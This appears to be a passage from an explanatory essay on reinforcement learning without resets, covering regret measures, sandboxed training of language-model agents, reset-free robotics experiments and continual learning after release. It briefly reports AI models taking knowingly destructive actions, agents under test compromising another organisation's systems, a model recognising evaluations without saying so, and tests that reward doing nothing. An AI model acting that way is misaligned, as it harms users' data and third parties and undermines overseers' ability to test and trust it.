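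An agent that never pulls a good lever has a regret of 50 throughout its lifetime, because at every point pulling the lever would have been better. If it pulls a bad lever, its regret shrinks to zero. The agent cannot tell the two cases apart beforehand, so it must eventually pull the lever to be hindsight rational in both. Asymptotic optimality also requires it to pull the lever eventually.

Bowling, Elelimy and their colleagues defend the comparison with an example. An agent starts in a state where staying gives a reward of 2 per step. It can switch to another state, where staying gives a reward of 1, but each switch between the states gives a reward of −10. The discount factor is 1/2. Once the agent has left the first state, staying where it is has a value of 2, while going back has a value of −8. Policy regret would still compare the agent with one that had never left, whose value is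 4. They question whether it makes sense to hold this against an agent that is now making the best of its situation.

This is a good way to judge how well the agent is acting now. It does not help someone decide whether to switch the agent on, because at that point the loss from its early mistakes can still be avoided.

Their other reply concerns agents that end up where they can learn nothing more. They suggest slowly lengthening the horizon H as the agent ages. This works when there is a way out. In the example with two states, if rewards count equally over the next 13 steps, going back earns 14 and staying earns 13, so an agent that stays has regret. But a longer horizon does not help in hell, where no alternative earns anything. They accept this, and say that an agent with no better alternative is doing the best it can in the world where it finds itself. In the lever example, a longer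 horizon makes matters worse by increasing the regret of leaving a good lever alone.

### Why the measure does not rank agents

Two agents in the same environment may soon face very different situations. Their deviation regrets then measure different things, so the agent with the lower regret is not necessarily better. Bowling and Elelimy call this "a fair objection". They think a partial ranking may be possible, and that benchmarks may still have to use expected reward.

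They add that ranking agents by expected reward also has a weakness. Suppose an agent must first choose between left and right, with no information about either. Left leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock. Right leads to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. A mediocre learner that happens to go left will earn more than an excellent learner that goes right and eventually wins most of its games of Go, so the ranking would reflect one uninformed choice.

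A supporter of the Legg–Hutter measure could reply that a good test uses many environments. If the easy game were on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half, luck with the first move would even out and the better learner would score higher. This reply is sound, but it requires someone to choose the environments and their weights, and the Legg–Hutter measure is relative because it depends on that choice.

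### What each side gives up

The Bayesian tradition assumes that the true environment is among the agent's candidates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) explains why this assumption is hard to satisfy for an agent that is part of its world. An agent larger than its environment could represent every possible version of it, but an agent inside the environment cannot, and an exact model of the world would have to include a model of the agent as large as the agent itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point about AIXI, which can consider all computable environments only because it is itself uncomputable.

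The big world hypothesis does not directly refute the Bayesian assumption that the true environment is in the agent's class of candidates. A short program may be able to describe the laws of physics, as Leike's defence of the assumption suggests, even if working out their consequences for a single city takes more computation than any agent has. The true environment could then be in the class, but the agent could not use it in practice. A Bayesian agent of realistic size would have to use simpler candidates, all of them wrong, so the theorems that require a true candidate would no longer apply.

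This assumption lets Bayesians assess an action before anyone takes it. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.6 to the lever being bad has a reason not to pull it, and its designer can compare agents by their expected reward from the first step onward. Hindsight rationality assumes nothing about which environments are likely, so it gives an agent no reason to avoid an action whose consequences the agent has never seen.

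Designers can restore some of the foresight through their choice of deviations. If they leave "pull the lever" out of the set, an agent incurs no regret for never pulling it, and the measure then covers only how well the agent adapts in other ways. But designers need to know in advance which levers might be dangerous.

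## Do today's learning systems face a single unresettable environment?

Today's learning systems mostly train in environments that can be reset, but once people start using them, they face a single environment that cannot be. Language-model agents are programs that predict text and can also run commands, edit files and use websites. Developers train them in software environments that can be restarted. After release, the same agents act on people's files, accounts and machines, where some actions cannot be undone.

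### Training with resets

Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it to act. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model released in September 2026, says the model was built with pre-training (the prediction stage), reinforcement learning and alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a similar order for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model. The model learned from internet text, other datasets and text generated by other models, and then went through "substantial post-training". The prediction stage has no traps, because a wrong prediction does no lasting harm.

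*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek runs reinforcement learning in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments set up for one task. The model works on a task in a sandbox, a program scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model. One unit of the company's infrastructure creates about three million sandboxes on a typical day, with up to 380,000 running at once. The system can save a sandbox's disk at any point and later start a new sandbox from that copy. Practice can therefore begin from any saved moment, which a textbook reset does not allow.

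In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that Amazon's system created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. Each run used only 24 to 88 starting images, so an average run created hundreds of sandboxes from each image. In a typical task, the agent receives a software project and a description of a fault. When it finishes, the trainer copies its changes into a second sandbox made from the same image and runs tests there to determine the reward.

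The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares several attempts at the same task. In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a study of sandboxes that use fewer computing resources, each update used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, with a separate environment for each of the 128 attempts. If two of the eight attempts at a task pass the tests and receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts are then 0.75 above the average and the failed ones 0.25 below it. The algorithm makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. The comparison is fair because all eight attempts start with the same files.

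A strategy that does well on average over many attempts may be a bad choice for an agent with only one life. Suppose an agent stakes all its money on each of 100 coin tosses, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The average final wealth is about 131 times the original stake, but an agent that gets 50 heads and 50 tails has only 0.5% of its stake left. The average is high because a few agents become extremely rich. Baumann et al. (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Ergodic Reward Increments*, developed an algorithm for such cases. It learns to transform the agent's returns so that the expected gain matches the average gain over one long life, and then optimises the transformed returns. For the coin game, taking the logarithm of the agent's wealth is one such transformation.

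### What changes when the agent goes to work

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can keep learning after release. The agent can store experience in memories or reusable skills, or it can update the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Storing experience leaves the weights unchanged, but it still counts as learning in general reinforcement learning. For example, an agent has learned if it reads yesterday's notes about a failed command and tries something else.

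The theorems about endless exploration, including the destruction theorem, do not apply directly to such an agent, because they assume an optimality guarantee that nobody has given a language model. Nothing built into a model with frozen weights makes it try every plan repeatedly, so it may miss opportunities, as AIXI does.

Training on text also gives the agent some of the knowledge that Kosoy thinks it needs before it meets a trap. People have written a lot about what happens when someone deletes a production database or mixes the wrong chemicals, so a model can recognise these dangers without causing an accident first. This knowledge is uneven, and it helps with new dangers only to the extent that they resemble old ones.

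The heaven and hell problem remains, because the argument applies to every policy, however the agent acquired it. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out a folder that may or may not hold the only copy of some records. If nothing the agent can inspect distinguishes the two cases, it can't work out what to do, however well trained or intelligent it is. It can ask the user, who then acts as its mentor, but the user may not know either.

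The companies' own tests show that the danger is real. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analyses of its internal workings indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take potentially destructive actions such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is a large improvement, but the remaining incidents may still be irreversible.

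Training itself can have permanent effects if an agent gets out of its sandbox, because restarting the sandbox does not undo what the agent did elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks after agents under test compromised another organisation's systems.

A developer can learn from one copy's mistake and train a safer successor, as later generations of people learn from earlier ones' mistakes in Kosoy's account of human history. But copies of a model share weights, so they may well make the same mistake in many places on the same day, whereas people rarely all try the same unusual thing at once.

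### Taking resets away from robots

Robotics researchers have tried to do without resets during training, because each one may require a person to pick up a dropped object or set a fallen robot on its feet. *Leave no Trace* (2017) describes agents that learn a second policy to undo the task so that they can practise it again. In one simulated task, agents had to learn to swing a ball into a cup without outside resets. An agent with both policies succeeded. An agent that practised only the catching did not learn to catch a ball that started below the cup, although nothing in the task was irreversible.

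Sharma and colleagues, who ran the door and peg experiments described earlier, built a benchmark of six simulated tasks, called EARL, to compare such methods. The environment reset once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, about a thousandth of the usual frequency. They trained four algorithms under these conditions and, for comparison, a standard algorithm with frequent resets. The table gives the final policy's score, averaged over five runs. The maximum is 1 in the first three tasks. The others use their own scales, and higher is better.

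| Task | Best result with rare resets | Result with frequent resets |
|---|---|---|
| Move a mug to a coaster | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Close a door | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insert a peg | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Operate kitchen appliances | −2,639 | 1,204 |
| Pick up a light bulb with a robot hand | 729 | 2,029 |
| Walk to places in a pen | −186 | −42 |

Sharma and colleagues suggest that frequent resets help by keeping the agent near the places that matter for the task. When they plotted where the agents had been, the gripper in the mug task had drifted into the corners of the table, and the walking robot had sometimes wandered far from its goals. These agents could have gone back, but they spent much of their training in situations where they learned little.

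*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports that the standard algorithm could fail when researchers removed only the resets that occur after a fixed time and kept those that follow a fall. The study leaves out learning to stand up again after a fall, which it calls much harder and perhaps impossible with the usual rewards.

Other results are more encouraging. *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset* (2023) reports higher success than ordinary episodic training, with 99.97% fewer resets, in a task where an agent searches simulated rooms for an object. The method decides when to reset by detecting signs that the agent has made an irreversible change. A few well-timed resets may thus replace many routine ones, at least in a task that consists mainly of moving around.

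### One life, with earlier experience

In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied a setting closer to that of a released agent, which they call single-life reinforcement learning. The agent has data from a related environment and gets one long trial to complete a task in a changed one. Their motivating example is a rescue robot in a collapsed building, with data from before the collapse.

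In four simulated tasks, the agent had to move a mug from an unfamiliar position, cross a flat surface in a strong wind, run over hurdles it had never encountered, or close both a microwave and a cabinet after practising each separately. Each method had ten separate trials per task, with different random seeds. In each trial, the agent had up to 200,000 steps to succeed, with no resets.

Agents that relied on ordinary reinforcement learning often drifted into unfamiliar situations and stayed there, because their estimates of future reward were unreliable so far from anything they had seen. Chen and colleagues therefore added a reward for getting back to familiar ground:

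new reward in state s = task reward in s − log(1 − q(s))

Here q(s) is a classifier's estimate of how likely s is to come from the agent's earlier data. The bonus is about 2.3 if q(s) is 0.9 and about 0.1 if q(s) is 0.1. In the paper's own method, QWALE, the classifier gives more weight to earlier states from which the agent expected a high reward. The agent is therefore drawn toward the most useful earlier states, including those close to completing the task.

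| Successful lives out of ten | Mug | Wind | Hurdles | Kitchen | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 19 |
| Standard algorithm with a bonus for novelty | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Bonus for any familiar state | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 26 |
| QWALE | 9 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 35 |

The novelty bonus worsened results overall. With only ten lives per cell, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the gap between 15 and 35 is hard to explain that way. An agent with one task to finish and useful prior experience seems to gain more from returning to what it knows than from exploring.

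These agents had one life only in a limited sense. Chen and colleagues assume that the environment has no inescapable states apart from success, so the agent can recover from any mistake. They modified the running robot so that it could get up after landing on its back. Five of QWALE's 40 lives still failed, all because time ran out.

### Experiments with irreversible states

Other researchers have added traps to the environment. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a maze with trenches that the agent cannot climb out of, tables where it cannot recover a mug or a peg that it drops off the edge, and a running robot that cannot right itself. The agent learns to request a reset when it needs one. The paper used ordinary training with frequent resets as the upper bound on success.

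Lee (2025), in *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments*, a paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, tried to make such agents less dependent on their designers. Earlier methods needed task-specific knowledge to identify irreversible states, such as a rule that a mug beyond the table's edge is lost, and they handled only a narrow range of starting positions and goals. Lee's algorithm, RSA, trains one policy to do the task and another to reset it. It has two further components:

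- **A curriculum.** RSA sends the agent to practise from states that are neither trivial nor far too hard for it, judging by its recent progress. *Self-Supervised Curriculum Generation*, as *Self-Supervised Curriculum Generation for Autonomous Reinforcement Learning without Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) is titled in brief, had already used a curriculum that adapts to the agent in mazes and in tasks with objects.
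- **A detector of irreversible states.** RSA encodes how the agent behaves in a state instead of the state itself. A robot that has dropped its peg may grope about in much the same way wherever the peg landed, so one example can help it recognise others.

RSA outperformed earlier algorithms with fewer manual resets, in both reversible and irreversible environments. This reduces the human work of training, but the agent still depended on resets. The detector also presumably needs examples of behaviour in irreversible states, so the agent has to get stuck before it can learn to avoid getting stuck, and without resets it may never recover from the first time.

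An agent can benefit greatly from undoing its mistakes where the environment allows it, but a robot that drives off a real cliff cannot undo the fall. *Learning to Undo* (2025) tested an agent that estimates whether its actions are reversible and returns to an earlier state after a bad move. In a small grid world with a cliff, this cut falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average reward per episode by 55%. Further tests showed that the rollback was the critical component.

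### Should a released system keep learning?

Behdin and colleagues argue that many released systems should never stop learning. They object to what they call "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it, and train it again when its performance has dropped too far. Their argument applies when the agent cannot find or store an optimal policy, which the big world hypothesis implies is true for most real tasks. It also requires that the agent still receive a trustworthy reward signal after release, a condition they call "measurable deployment".

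They give four reasons why a frozen policy goes out of date. The agent's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. The world also changes by itself, the operators may revise their goals, and situations arise that training never covered. In a simulated example, friction slowly builds up in a pendulum's joint. A frozen policy eventually fails to control the pendulum, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance.

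Their best evidence comes from two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. Each cycle of collecting data and releasing an updated model takes 1.5 to 2 hours. After one improvement through reinforcement learning, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft used continual learning to match drivers with passengers, which added more than $30 million a year to its revenue.

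Mistakes do little harm in both examples. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, and a passenger with a badly chosen driver waits a few minutes longer. The examples are good evidence that systems can learn on the job when errors are this minor and feedback is plentiful. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that can delete records or transfer money, and the companies investing in agents that learn from experience will have to deal with both kinds of work.

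The reason to stop a system from learning before release is that people can then test it first. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its system card on the final versions of its models, and OpenAI's results on 54,000 simulated tasks likewise describe the model it tested. If a model's weights changed every two hours, such results would soon be out of date. Lyft's engineers faced this problem. They wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they alternated between the old and new policies in live operation to check the new one before releasing it worldwide.

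Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy is no safer in the long run, because it either degrades or depends on people to notice and intervene. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds that developers have to decide how large a drop in performance justifies retraining, and cannot always take an agent out of service to retrain it. But the paper also points out that new training can damage old skills, and that this loss is more dangerous in an agent that is still acting.

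For agents that can do permanent harm, the case for testing first seems stronger. Developers can update a copy, test it and then release it, and if it turns out badly they can restore the old weights, even when they can't reset the world. Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback policy ready. They accept that scheduled retraining is also a form of learning, and object mainly that people, rather than the agent, decide when it happens. That human decision is a useful safeguard where a bad update could do lasting damage.

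Testing a frozen model also has limits. An agent with a growing memory may behave differently after a month of work than it did in the tests. Anthropic also found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, meaning that the model recognised it was being tested, sometimes without mentioning this in its output. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in real work if the model can tell the two apart.

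### Simulation as a substitute for resets

In a simulator, an agent can make fatal mistakes without doing harm. It can also restart from any situation, run thousands of copies at once and practise emergencies that would be rare or expensive in reality. Behdin and colleagues note that controllers for high-altitude balloons and for tokamaks, machines that confine hot plasma for fusion research, learned offline in simulators and were then deployed unchanged.

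The real world differs from any simulation of it. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to measure exactly, real cameras produce different images from simulated ones, sensors respond late, and parts wear out. How much such errors matter depends on whether the agent can recover from their effects. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step in a simulated warehouse that lacks one hazard, and the real hazard strikes on average once in 1,000 steps:

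| Over a million steps | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Prediction of the simulator | 1,000,000 |
| Reality, if the robot loses ten steps each time | about 990,000 |
| Reality, if the hazard wrecks the robot | about 1,000 |

The simulator is equally wrong in the last two rows because it omits the hazard, so more practice in it would not help. Its prediction is off by 1% when the damage can be repaired, but a thousand times too high when the damage is permanent. The robot can learn about the hazard from experience only in the first case, because permanent damage ends its operation the first time it occurs.

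Engineers can vary friction, lighting and other details during training so that the policy works across many versions of the simulated world. They can also combine simulation with a little real practice. Behdin and colleagues cite a robot that learned to grasp objects with 5,000 real samples instead of 580,000. Varying the details prepares the robot only for differences that someone thought to include, so a robot trained on a thousand simulated floor surfaces but no stairs learns nothing about stairs. Similarly, a Bayesian agent can prepare only for environments in its class.

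Software agents face a smaller gap between training and real use, since a sandbox can run the same programs as a real machine, but Yan and colleagues still found errors in the rewards. They took 500 tasks with known correct solutions and graded the solutions under different conditions, such as with and without network access. Fifteen of the solutions passed under some conditions and failed under others. In two tasks, the tests passed without any change to the code, so an agent would have earned the full reward for doing nothing. Yan and colleagues now check for both problems before training starts. They also found that a reset can be incomplete, because the standard commands for restoring a software project do not restore things around it such as installed packages and running processes.

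A sandbox also removes most of the consequences that make a mistake serious. An agent that deletes the wrong files there loses at most the reward for one attempt, so it has as little reason to be careful as Leike's Atari player. Designers have to include a penalty for permanent damage in the reward, so they must work out beforehand which files someone would miss.
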